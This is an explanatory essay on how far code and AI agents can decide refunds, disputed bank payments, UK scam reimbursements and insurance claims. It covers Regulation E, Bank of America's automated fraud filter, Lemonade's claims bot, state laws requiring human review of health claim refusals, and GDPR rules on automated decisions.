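It is better to use a flag as a reason to ask for more evidence, such as a second photograph from another angle with today's order number on a piece of paper beside the kettle. An honest customer can usually take one in a minute, although image generators may soon produce one equally well. A return is harder to fake, but the postage may cost much of what the shop would save. The postage is clearly worth paying for expensive goods.

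Models can apparently hold back a refund when somebody points out warning signs. In one of Stettler and colleagues' tests, an agent was looking into a duplicate charge when its user mentioned a disposable email address and failed payments. The agent was supposed to start a fraud investigation and advise against a refund until that was finished. Agents passed in 53 to 55 of 60 attempts, depending on how they received their tools. The test gives less evidence of whether an agent would notice such signs without being told.

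A limit on the number of claims is most likely to block genuine claims from the customers who order most, even though it applies equally to everyone. If 2% of parcels arrive damaged, a customer who places 100 orders a year has about a 14% chance of receiving at least four damaged ones. A rule that refuses the fourth claim in a year would deny her a refund, yet allow false claims from someone who placed three orders and claimed on all of them. Comparing claims with orders fixes this, but it can't justify refusing a genuine claim, because a customer is owed the same refund for the fourth damaged item as for the first. Cases with a high count should therefore go to a staff member, who can look at the photographs and ask whether the courier repeatedly mishandles the customer's parcels.

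## Disputed payments and fraud refunds in banking

When a customer reports a payment she didn't make, a US bank has less freedom than a shop, which can mostly decide for itself how to handle a doubtful refund claim. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the detailed rules under it, require the bank to investigate before it refuses to return the money. They cover debit cards, cash machines and most other electronic payments from a consumer's account, while credit cards have separate rules.

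### Fixed deadlines and a reasonable investigation

Suppose that on Monday 6 April 2026 a customer tells her bank that someone spent $300 with her debit card at a shop she has never visited. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, sets out the deadlines in a settlement with Bank of America, the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022):

- The bank normally has ten business days, until 20 April, to investigate and tell her the result.
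- It can take longer if it puts the $300 back in her account provisionally by 20 April. The usual limit is then 45 calendar days from her report.
- For debit card purchases the limit is 90 days, so this bank has until 5 July. The same limit applies to payments started outside the US and to those made within 30 days of the first deposit into the account.

Once the bank finishes its investigation, it has three business days to report the result to the customer. If it finds no error, it must explain this in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it used, according to *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks.

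Code can calculate all these dates from a calendar and the payment record, but the programmer has to know the exceptions. For example, a withdrawal from a cash machine inside a shop doesn't count as a debit card purchase, so a program that relies on the merchant's address would give the bank 90 days when it has only 45.

The rules also fix amounts. A customer whose card is stolen can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report within 60 days of her statement, there is no cap on later losses that reporting in time would have prevented. Applying these limits still takes judgment, because the bank must allow a "reasonable" extra period if she was late for a good reason, such as a long hospital stay.

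Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the official interpretation of this part of Regulation E, the bank no longer has to follow the investigation procedure after the 60 days. But if the customer says the payment was unauthorised, the bank must still apply the separate limits on her losses before leaving her to bear any of them. A programmer could easily make the mistake of writing a rule that refuses every claim after 60 days.

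The investigation has to be "reasonable", and the bank needs a reasonable basis for concluding that there was no error. Where the bank has no agreement with the other party to a payment, the CFPB lists records that may be relevant, including the account's recent transactions and the distance between the payment and the customer's home or usual area. The list ends with any other information "appropriate to resolve the claim", so no programmer can complete it in advance. Code can collect the records and calculate the distance, but someone has to decide whether a payment 40 miles from home is suspicious for a customer who drives a delivery van.

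A bank may correct an account in the customer's favour without investigating. Code can therefore approve a claim on its own, but it can't lawfully refuse one on its own unless its checks amount to a reasonable investigation.

### When a customer has given notice

The deadlines run from the customer's notice of error, so the bank has to recognise that notice when it arrives. The notice can be spoken or written, and the customer doesn't need to use the word "dispute" or mention Regulation E. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, the notice has to let the bank identify the customer and her account, and indicate why she believes there is an error. She should also give the type, date and amount of the error as far as she can.

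The table applies the CFPB's interpretation to some invented messages to a bank's customer service agent.

| Message | Notice of error? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Has my $60 electricity payment gone out?" | No | She is checking on a payment, not claiming that it is wrong |
| "What's this $60 in Reno? I've never been to Reno." | Probably | She gives a reason to think that the payment isn't hers |
| "I've lost my card." | Not by itself | She hasn't suggested that anyone used it |
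| "I've lost my card and there's less in here than I thought." | Probably | She suggests that someone may have used it |
| "Can you send me the details of the 3 March payment?" | Yes, unless she clearly wants a copy for her tax or other records | Regulation E treats such requests as errors by default |

A filter for "dispute", "fraud" and "unauthorised" would miss every message in the table. A language model should do much better, but it can make the mistake of trying to help by guessing at an explanation. It might answer the Reno question with "That's probably a subscription", and the customer might reply "Oh, OK." The bank's duties end if a customer voluntarily withdraws her notice, but it is doubtful whether accepting the agent's guess counts as doing so.

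If the agent misses a notice, later dates are also wrong. Suppose the customer's message on 6 April was the one about Reno, and the agent treated it as small talk. When she phones on 17 April to dispute the payment, the bank's software opens a case that day and calculates a deadline of 1 May, although the correct deadline is 20 April.

The bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for referring them there when they try another route. An agent that can't accept disputes therefore still has to recognise one to give the customer the right number. The bank may also ask for a signed statement, but it can't wait for the statement before it starts or finishes investigating. A system that creates a case only when the customer has completed every field of a form would break this rule. Consumer Compliance Outlook's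 *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that bank examiners list failure to start investigations promptly among common violations.

Adding a "report a problem" button next to each payment helps because pressing it needs no interpretation, but the report still has to reach the people who investigate it. In 2024 the CFPB found that Apple, which designed the screens for disputing Apple Card payments, had failed to pass some disputes to Goldman Sachs, the bank that had to investigate them. Apple Card is a credit card, so different dispute rules applied, but a debit card button could fail in the same way.

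It is probably safest for the agent to flag anything that might be a notice, and for code to open a case, record the time of the customer's first message and set the deadlines. The agent shouldn't be able to close the case. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a staff member's time, while a missed notice can cost the customer her money and put the bank in breach of the law.

In a June 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, before most banks used language models, the CFPB warned that a chatbot might fail to recognise that a customer was invoking her federal rights. Regulation E makes no exception for conversations with software, so the bank's duties are the same whether she writes to an AI agent or speaks to a staff member.

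### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America automated the investigation of disputed payments itself. During the pandemic, 12 states paid unemployment and other benefits on prepaid debit cards that the bank issued. As the number of benefit claims rose in 2020, cardholders also disputed more payments, saying they hadn't made them.

Before 28 September 2020, the bank's investigations could include comparing a payment's location with the cardholder's home and habits, watching footage from its own cash machines, and contacting the cardholder. That day, it introduced an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank skipped those investigative steps, automatically decided that no error had occurred, and froze the account.

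In the terms used for refund agents, the filter was a hard-coded check, but it took over a decision that the law leaves to judgment. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* calls it "a simple set of flags". It was not an AI agent, and it didn't talk to customers or interpret what they had written.

The order doesn't describe the three indicators. In a later class action, the plaintiffs alleged that the bank had used one of them, "Indicator 1", as the only basis for summarily refusing claims, according to the *Order Granting Class Certification*.

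A hypothetical example shows what the bank lost by dropping the other steps. Two cardholders each dispute a $500 cash withdrawal, and both reports meet the same indicator. Camera footage shows that one cardholder withdrew the money and that a stranger made the other withdrawal. The filter has to refuse both claims because it checks only the indicator. Similarly, a check that reads only a tool call can't distinguish a customer who agreed from one who never answered.

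Over about eight months, the filter refused around 188,000 reports from people who were wrongly refused under the CFPB's definition. The bank also applied the filter to old cases and reversed refunds on more than 11,000 reports from Californians that it had already investigated and paid. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

Cardholders with frozen accounts couldn't spend the money on their cards or receive new benefits, in some cases for months. The CFPB links the freezes to late fees and unpaid phone and utility bills, and says some cardholders also faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

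Getting an account unfrozen was especially hard in California. The bank generally told cardholders there to prove their identity again to the state's employment department. It hadn't warned the department about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls per person. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls.

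The bank should have expected the filter to make mistakes. In an internal presentation from September 2020, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, but called this "unmanageable" at such volumes. From 18 March 2021 the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, which let people prove their identity to the bank directly, but it kept using the filter alone to refuse reports until 8 June.

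That same month, the injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results at all when investigating claims by Californians in the class action.

### The penalties and what remains of the orders

On 14 July 2022, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

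The CFPB's order also requires the bank to compensate cardholders. The bank must repay the disputed transfers it wrongly refused to refund, add a lump sum for the harm of being without the money, and let people claim more by sending evidence of larger losses to an independent administrator. The CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*, puts the financial harm at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

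For these cards, the order bans the bank from refusing a report or freezing an account "solely" because of an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all the relevant information, including its own records. The ban is narrower than the California injunction because the bank can still treat a flag as one piece of evidence or as a reason to look at a case sooner. If a staff member confirmed every flag without opening the file, the bank would be complying at most nominally.

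The OCC has ended its order. *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (Reg Report, 2026) lists it among three terminations announced on 18 June 2026, and *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) confirms that it was the order about benefit cards. The OCC ends an order when the bank has complied with it, when the remaining parts are outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves them into a new order (OCC, 2026), so the termination doesn't mean the OCC has changed its mind about the filter.

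The CFPB's order appears to be still in force. By its terms, it lasts until at least July 2027 unless the CFPB ends it early. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026) doesn't list it. That list, by the advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, runs to 13 July 2026. This is good evidence but not proof, since the groups could have missed a termination.

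The same list shows how much US enforcement has weakened. The CFPB has dropped 23 pending cases since the change of administration and ended or softened at least 23 settled ones. On one day in September 2025, it ended both the Apple order and its order against U.S. Bank, which had also frozen benefit cards on suspicion of fraud without giving people an adequate way to verify their identities. Banks still have the same duties under Regulation E, but less reason to fear that the CFPB will enforce them.

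Customers can also sue. On 18 August 2026, a federal court in California refused to rule for Bank of America without a trial in a case brought on behalf of more than 100,000 cardholders. The cardholders are seeking triple and punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, by their lawyers at Altshuler Berzon. The surviving claims include breaches of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, negligence and breach of contract, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). The court hasn't yet decided whether the bank is liable.

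### Scam refunds in the United Kingdom

Regulation E protects customers when somebody else takes their money, but generally not when a fraudster tricks them into sending it themselves. The CFPB sued three large banks and the operator of the payment network Zelle in December 2024 for letting fraud spread on the network, but it dropped the case in March 2025.

Since 7 October 2024, Payment Systems Regulator rules have required UK banks to reimburse consumers who were tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, the system behind most UK bank transfers. Similar rules cover CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. The table gives the main parts of the rules as they stood when they began.

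| Part of the rules | Content | Fixed or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim | Fixed |
| Excess | The bank may deduct up to £100 | Fixed |
| Time to claim | 13 months from the last payment to the fraudster | Fixed |
| Time to pay | Five business days, or up to 35 if the bank needs more information | Fixed, though the bank judges whether it needs more |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving banks share the refund equally | Fixed |
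| Was it a scam? | A quarrel with a genuine builder over bad work doesn't count | Judged |
| Gross negligence | The bank can refuse if the customer ignored certain precautions through gross negligence | Judged |
| Vulnerability | No excess or negligence test if vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect herself | Judged |

Fixed limits can also change. The regulator planned a maximum refund of £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 only weeks before the rules took effect, so a bank should keep the figure in a setting that staff can update without rewriting the code.

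The precautions are to pay attention to warnings from the bank or the police, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and agree to a police report. To refuse a refund because a customer fell short of these, the bank has to show gross negligence, which means a very significant degree of carelessness. Code can confirm when a warning appeared on the customer's screen, but not whether it was specific enough to make her think again or whether someone on the phone was telling her it was routine.

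Vulnerability is even harder to assess. A bank may have a note that a customer is 84 or has dementia, but age alone doesn't make her vulnerable to a particular scam, and many vulnerable customers have no note on file. A man of 35 whose wife died last week may be unable to think clearly about a call from someone pretending to be the police. An agent that takes the first report should pass on what he says about his circumstances instead of recording only whether he is vulnerable.

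UK regulation of the agents themselves is fairly simple so far. Under the CMA's guidance on AI agents, a bank would struggle to blame the software if its agent wrongly told a scam victim that she had no claim.

### One scam under both sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a caller claiming to be from a customer's bank warns her that criminals can see her account and persuades her to move $4,000 (or £4,000, depending on the country) to a "safe account". The next morning she writes to the bank's agent, "I moved my savings like your colleague asked. When will the new account show up in my app?"

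She hasn't reported a scam because she doesn't know there was one. The agent has to realise that the bank has no such colleague. It should then hand the case over immediately, since the receiving bank may still be able to stop the money. A refund deadline won't help the agent notice the scam.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the payment? | The customer, so it probably isn't "unauthorised" | The customer, so the scam rules apply |
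| What must the banks refund? | Normally nothing under Regulation E | £3,900, or £4,000 without the excess |
| When? | No refund deadline | Within five business days, unless the sending bank needs more information |
| What is left to judge? | Whether she really sent it herself | Whether she was grossly negligent or vulnerable |

If the UK bank deducts the full excess, each of the two banks bears £1,950. Once a staff member settles the last row, a program can do the rest.

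Now suppose the caller got her to install a program that let him control her laptop, and he pressed "send". In the US, the payment is then unauthorised, so the bank has to investigate and would normally owe her a refund. Her carelessness in letting him in doesn't increase her share of the loss. In the UK, the claim moves to older rules on unauthorised payments, which generally require a faster refund but have an exception for gross negligence.

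The bank's records could look almost the same in both versions, showing that the payment was made with her password, laptop and home internet connection. A hard-coded check that refused any claim involving a payment from the customer's usual device would wrongly refuse her claim in the second version. The bank may find the difference only if someone asks what was happening on her screen, which is presumably why US law requires an investigation.

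### The case for fixed rules

Bank of America had reasons to want a fixed rule in 2020. American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* quotes the bank calling the thefts "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history". The bank has an interest in saying this, but the CFPB also acknowledges that fraud was a real problem. Leaving everything to staff wasn't working well either. From May to July 2020, cardholders waited nearly two hours on average to reach the division that took their reports, and the bank missed some legal deadlines.

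A fixed rule lets a bank decide claims immediately and treat customers with the same facts the same way, whereas a tired staff member may believe a fluent caller more readily than a nervous one. The rule also leaves a record of exactly which condition decided each case.

The filter gave quick answers, but most were no use to a cardholder who then spent weeks trying to access her benefits. The UK deadline helps customers more because the bank must return the money by then, unless it has a reason to refuse or needs more information.

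The bank also treated customers unequally after the filter had made its decision. Until March 2021, Californians could avoid going back to the employment department only if their complaints of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Although the filter was equally harsh to everyone, this exception favoured people with connections. A system that ignored vulnerable customers' circumstances would be more uniform but less fair, and the UK rules deliberately treat these customers differently.

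The audit trail is the best of the three arguments. Because the bank had applied one filter to everybody, the CFPB could define who had been harmed and order payments by a common method. If hundreds of staff had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to reread every file to find them. But a log entry of "indicator met" gives a refused customer nothing to answer, because it records how the bank reached its decision without providing a reasonable basis for it.

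In both legal systems, fixed rules work better when they set the outcome that applies until someone makes a judgment. If a US bank can't finish investigating within ten business days, the customer normally gets a provisional credit. If a UK bank can't show gross negligence, it has to pay a valid claim. The filter did the opposite, and a cardholder lost her claim and her account without anyone having investigated her.

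A bank could therefore use code to open cases, track deadlines, issue provisional credits, and block any refusal unless a staff member has recorded the evidence for it. The code could also pay small claims immediately. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and a $40 investigation would catch every false claim. Paying a $300 claim without investigating would lose $30 on average, which is less than the cost of investigating. The two would be equal for a $400 claim.

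That break-even point falls quickly if fraudsters learn about the policy. If four claims in ten are false, it is only $100. The bank would need to keep a running total of refunds for each customer and each day, as with a shop's goodwill payments, and have someone check a random sample of paid claims for a rise in the share of false ones. If the share rises, the bank can lower the threshold and investigate more claims, which delays refunds to some honest customers but doesn't deny them.

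## Approving and refusing insurance claims

How much of an insurance claim can be decided by code depends on what the policy's terms refer to. Some policies pay when a published measurement passes a threshold. Payment under most household policies depends partly on how the customer behaved and what their belongings were worth.

### A late flight and a stolen laptop

From September 2017 until the end of 2019, the French insurer AXA sold flight-delay cover called Fizzy. It began with flights between Paris and the United States, according to Insurance Times' *AXA is the latest entrant into the flight delay market*. If a customer's flight was late enough, the system sent a preset amount to her bank account without waiting for a claim. AXA recorded each purchase on Ethereum, a public ledger copied across many computers, so that nobody could quietly change the contract afterwards, its research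 director told Sit (2017) in *French insurer adds fizz to flight delay cover*.

Insurers call flight delay cover like AXA's Fizzy parametric. Code can decide the whole claim by comparing the delay with 120 minutes, but someone still has to define the comparison. Insurance Times describes Fizzy as paying for delays of "more than two hours", while Ledger Insights' *AXA withdraws blockchain flight delay compensation experiment* describes it as paying for "two hours or more". The descriptions differ on whether a delay of exactly two hours qualifies.

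The policy also needs to define "late". *Germanwings v Henning* (2014) concerned the compensation that airlines owe for delays of three hours or more. The plane touched down 2 hours 58 minutes late and parked 3 hours 3 minutes late. The CJEU decided that a flight arrives when at least one door opens, so the passenger won. If an insurer defines such terms in the policy, code can apply the definitions to every flight.

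AXA told Artificial Lawyer that Fizzy had missed its commercial targets because demand was too low and the company hadn't found the right way to sell it (*AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech*, 2020). Neither reason suggests that the code paid the wrong people. AXA's climate division still offered parametric cover against natural disasters and argued that disputes and fraud are "not an issue" because the data comes from an independent source.

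A fixed delay threshold is too crude to decide flight insurance claims alone, because payments may not match losses. A traveller whose flight is 110 minutes late may miss the last train and pay for a hotel yet receive nothing, while another who spends a 130-minute delay reading in a lounge gets a payout. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Someone who sees a snowstorm forecast can also buy cover that morning, unless the insurer stops selling it in time.

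A household theft claim is much harder to handle with hard-coded rules. For example, a customer might report that someone stole a laptop from her flat while she was at work, and that she values it at $1,200. Her policy requires her to bear the first $250 of a loss, called the deductible, and to take reasonable care of her property.

| Question | Evidence | Recorded or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Was the policy in force that day? | Yes, in the insurer's database | Recorded |
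| Did somebody steal the laptop? | A police report, which repeats her account | Judged |
| Did she own it? | A receipt in her brother's name | Judged |
| Did she take reasonable care? | She left a ground-floor window ajar on a hot day | Judged |
| Did she answer honestly when she bought the policy? | She reported no earlier claims, but records show one from four years ago | The mismatch is recorded, but her reason for it is judged |
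| What is it worth? | It is three years old and no longer on sale | Judged, with similar models as a guide |
| Is the loss above $250? | Yes, on any likely valuation | Calculated from a judged value |

Whether a customer answered the insurer's questions honestly can affect how much the insurer pays, as well as whether it pays at all. Under the UK's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, if a customer carelessly gave a wrong answer and the insurer would otherwise have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion. For example, an insurer that charged £150 but would have charged £200 can pay 75% of the claim, or £750 on a £1,000 loss. If the wrong answer was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse the whole claim. A program can calculate the reduction, but somebody has to decide whether a customer who didn't mention an earlier claim forgot it or hid it.

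### Lemonade's claims bot

Like a bank, an insurer can let software approve claims but leave every refusal to a staff member. People often associate this design with the American insurer Lemonade, although the company describes a slightly different one.

At the end of 2025, Lemonade's claims bot, AI Jim, took 96% of first reports of a loss without human help, and about 55% of claims were automated from start to finish, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing to the US securities regulator. The bot sends staff any claim it has no authority to settle or that raises concerns. Customers support theft claims with receipts, details of the purchase, a video explaining what happened and sometimes a police report. The bot pays many simple theft and pet claims almost instantly, but in many cases a person also reviews the incident before approval.

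In a May 2021 blog post, Lemonade said it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would. Its reasons were that AI doesn't always produce the same result and has shown bias against some communities. Facial recognition could flag a person who seemed to be claiming under several identities, but human investigators then reviewed the claim.

The filing for Lemonade's 2020 stock market launch described AI Jim as paying or declining about a third of claims without human involvement. When CNN asked about this, a spokeswoman said that "AI Jim" was a brand name and that not everything under it used AI, according to *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Preset rules could reject a claim if the customer had no active policy or the loss was below the deductible.

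So Lemonade actually distinguished hard-coded refusals from judgment-based ones. Its filing for 2025 still says the bot has often "paid or declined" claims within seconds, so the 55% may include some refusals.

It is reasonable to let code refuse a claim when there is no policy, provided the customer can easily get a person to correct a wrong record. A rule that refuses claims below the deductible needs more care, because many pet policies apply the deductible to a year's bills together. If a customer with a $250 annual deductible submits a $150 bill in March and another in June, the insurer owes nothing for the first, but the second brings her total to $300. Code that rejects the March bill without adding it to the total will wrongly reject the June bill. A customer may also report a stolen phone and remember the next day that her headphones were in the same bag, which can raise the loss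 above the deductible.

### Fewer wrongful refusals, more overpayment

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims for $400 each after the deductible, and 100 of them are invalid. Its software accepts 20% of the invalid claims and rejects 5% of the valid ones. Staff make fewer mistakes, accepting 10% of invalid claims and rejecting 2% of valid ones, but each claim they read costs the insurer $40. The table compares three designs, with results rounded to whole claims.

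| | Software decides everything | Software approves, staff decide the rest | Staff decide everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that staff read | 0 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims refused | 45 | 1 | 18 |
| Invalid claims paid | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| Money paid on invalid claims | $8,000 | $11,200 | $4,000 |
| Staff cost | $0 | $5,000 | $40,000 |

When software decides every claim, it makes 65 mistakes, less than a third of which are overpayments. If staff handle every possible refusal instead, the total falls to 29, and 28 of those are overpayments. Customers lose much less, but the insurer pays more invalid claims, because staff can wrongly approve a claim that the software would have refused, and nobody reviews the claims the software approved.

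The insurer may still prefer this to having staff read everything. It pays an extra $7,200 on invalid claims and saves $35,000 in staff costs. Customers get their money sooner, and fewer of them complain or sue over a refusal. Lemonade reports that the cost of handling a claim in its pet business has fallen from $65 to $14. It also lists possible overpayment of claims by its algorithms as one of its main business risks.

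Automatic approval becomes less worthwhile as claims get larger. If error rates stay the same, the extra overpayments cancel out the savings in staff time once the average claim reaches about $1,940. An insurer can limit the size of claim that the bot may settle, and should also have staff check a random sample of approved claims.

Customers benefit only if staff read the 125 files properly. If staff just confirm the software's recommendation each time, 45 people with valid claims go unpaid, as they would without staff review, and the insurer wastes $5,000.

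### Laws on refusing health claims

Several US states now require a person to decide certain refusals, almost always in health insurance. Many of these refusals concern prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Insurers usually refuse because they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. Whether it is necessary depends on the patient's condition and can't be looked up in her policy.

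Since 1 January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI, algorithms or other software in their reviews. According to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, the law covers health care service plans, disability insurers (which in California include health insurers), specialised health insurers and their contractors. It also covers managed care under Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, so long as this doesn't put federal funding at risk.

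Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each refusal of a provider's claim on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source" (Arizona Legislature, *20-3103. Denial of claims; review of claims*). Because the section on claims does not mention AI, an insurer can't escape this duty by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. The section does not cover claims that patients submit themselves, or refusals for other reasons, such as an expired policy.

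RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven more states passed laws in 2026. The table lists the main duties in six of those states, based largely on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The law in the seventh state, Illinois, takes effect in January 2028.

| State | In force from | Main limit on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | A licensed professional must consider the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances |
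| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the initial review but can't be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | AI can't make the decision alone, and insurers must disclose its use |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified person must make the final decision if AI recommends refusing |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part before a refusal, and AI can't override the peer's judgment |
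| Utah | 1 January 2027 | The person refusing must use independent medical judgment |

Like the Bank of America order, a rule that software can't be the *sole* basis for a refusal arguably allows a reviewer to click "confirm" after a quick look. Utah and Arizona have stricter wording, which requires independent judgment. Texas goes further and bans automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", in the text quoted by the American Medical Association. Insurers there may still use them for administrative support and fraud detection. According to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), an Oklahoma bill, still pending in July 2026, would require a person to review each decision but would not require independent judgment.

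These laws don't apply to everyone with health cover. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical costs directly and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. In Medicare Advantage, where private companies provide cover mainly for people over 65, a federal rule requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity.

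### Household claims and data protection

The laws in the table would not help the customer with the stolen laptop, but a Florida bill, HB 527, would have. Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) reports that the bill required a qualified person to make refusals in several kinds of insurance, including property insurance. Property insurers would also have had to identify that person to the customer. The bill passed the state House on 5 March 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

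Older laws give claimants some protection. Most US states ban property and casualty insurers, among others, from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. UK rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. As with disputed bank payments, code can gather the evidence, but an insurer that refuses a claim under a fixed rule without considering that evidence hasn't investigated the claim.

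European data protection law applies to every kind of insurance when the claimant is an individual. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a $950 theft claim could well have such an effect. The insurer can make such a decision solely by automated means only if it is necessary for the contract, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the customer can demand human intervention, explain her side and contest the result.

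Article 22 of the GDPR covers preset rules as well as AI, so Lemonade's distinction between the two would not exempt a refusal in Germany, France or the Netherlands, where the company also sells insurance. Having an employee passively review the refusal may not exempt it either. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a claims score that staff nearly always follow.

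The UK relaxed its version in February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. An insurer may now generally automate significant decisions if it tells the customer and lets her respond, get a person involved and contest the result. A decision with no "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated, even if someone gives it a token signature. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records. They could affect a travel insurance claim for a broken leg, but not a pet insurance claim for the same injury, because the animal's records aren't data about a person's health.

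The American health laws mostly require a person to take part in the decision before the patient receives a refusal. European data protection law often allows an automated refusal and gives customers a right to human review afterwards, which helps only those who know about it and use it.

### Do reviewers examine the refusals?

The best-known evidence comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. They obtained internal records from the American health insurer Cigna and interviewed former staff. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then rejected the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

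Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Giving each request five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 78 full-time doctors over the same two months. Hiring that many doctors would reduce the savings for an insurer that adopted the program to save money.

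Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system mostly covered cheap, common tests, that the reviews happened after treatment and so didn't stop anyone from getting care, and that the program simply matched codes. More recently, its chief executive told a congressional committee that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance*. That could be true even if the investigation was right, because a fixed list of diagnoses isn't AI in the usual sense. California's law would still apply to such a program, since it also covers algorithms and other software.

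The 1.2 seconds show that the doctors didn't examine individual files, but not how many refusals were wrong. A study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2022) measured wrong refusals, but didn't look specifically at automated ones. Experts reviewed 250 refused prior authorisations and 250 refused payments from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies, all from one week of June 2019. About 13% of the refused authorisations and 18% of the refused payments had met Medicare's rules. Most of the wrong payment refusals came from mistakes in manual reviews, such as overlooking a document, or from errors in the companies' systems.

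An insurer can test whether its reviewers correct the software's mistakes. In the invented example, 45 of the 125 claims that reach staff are valid, so careful reviewers would overturn about 36% of the software's recommendations. A rate of 1% would be a clear warning that reviewers weren't checking claims carefully. A real insurer doesn't know the right rate beforehand, but it can give a random sample of claims to experienced staff without showing them the recommendations, then compare their decisions with those of the usual reviewers.

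Washington will require insurers to report what share of their prior authorisation refusals were made with help from AI. That figure alone won't show whether an insurer's doctors overturn a third of the AI's recommendations or approve them in batches. As in a bank, code could block a refusal until the reviewer has recorded the evidence, but it can't make sure the reviewer has thought about the evidence.

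### Before a decision

Customers often ask whether they are covered before they make a claim, and an agent may answer. Lemonade reports that software handles over half of its customer inquiries without a person, and that customers ask about coverage, among other subjects. Suppose the customer in the theft case asks, "Someone got in through the window and took my laptop. Am I covered?" The table shows some possible replies.

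| Reply | Safe to send? |
|---|---|
| "Yes, you'll get $950." | No. Nobody has yet judged her care or the laptop's value |
| "You left a window open, so it isn't worth claiming." | No. It refuses her before anyone has looked at the claim |
| "Your policy covers theft from your home, with a $250 deductible. It also asks you to take reasonable care of your belongings. We haven't made a decision on your claim yet." | Yes, if the terms come from her own policy |
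| "Please send the receipt and the police report number if you have them. You can start the claim here." | Yes |

An insurer may have to answer for an agent's wrong promise, as Air Canada did. A reply that discourages a customer from filing a claim may do more harm, because the laws on human review apply to decisions on claims and requests, and she may never submit either. Code can reduce this risk by adding a link to the claim form whenever a customer reports a loss, whatever else the agent writes. The agent can look up limits and deductibles in her policy record, but it should leave the question of whether she took "reasonable care" to the person who will decide the claim.

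The agent can ask what happened and save the answer before it explains the policy's terms. If it first explains that the policy excludes thefts through unlocked doors and then asks whether the door was locked, a dishonest customer will know what to answer. Refusing to explain the terms at all would be unfair to honest customers, who are entitled to read their own policy.

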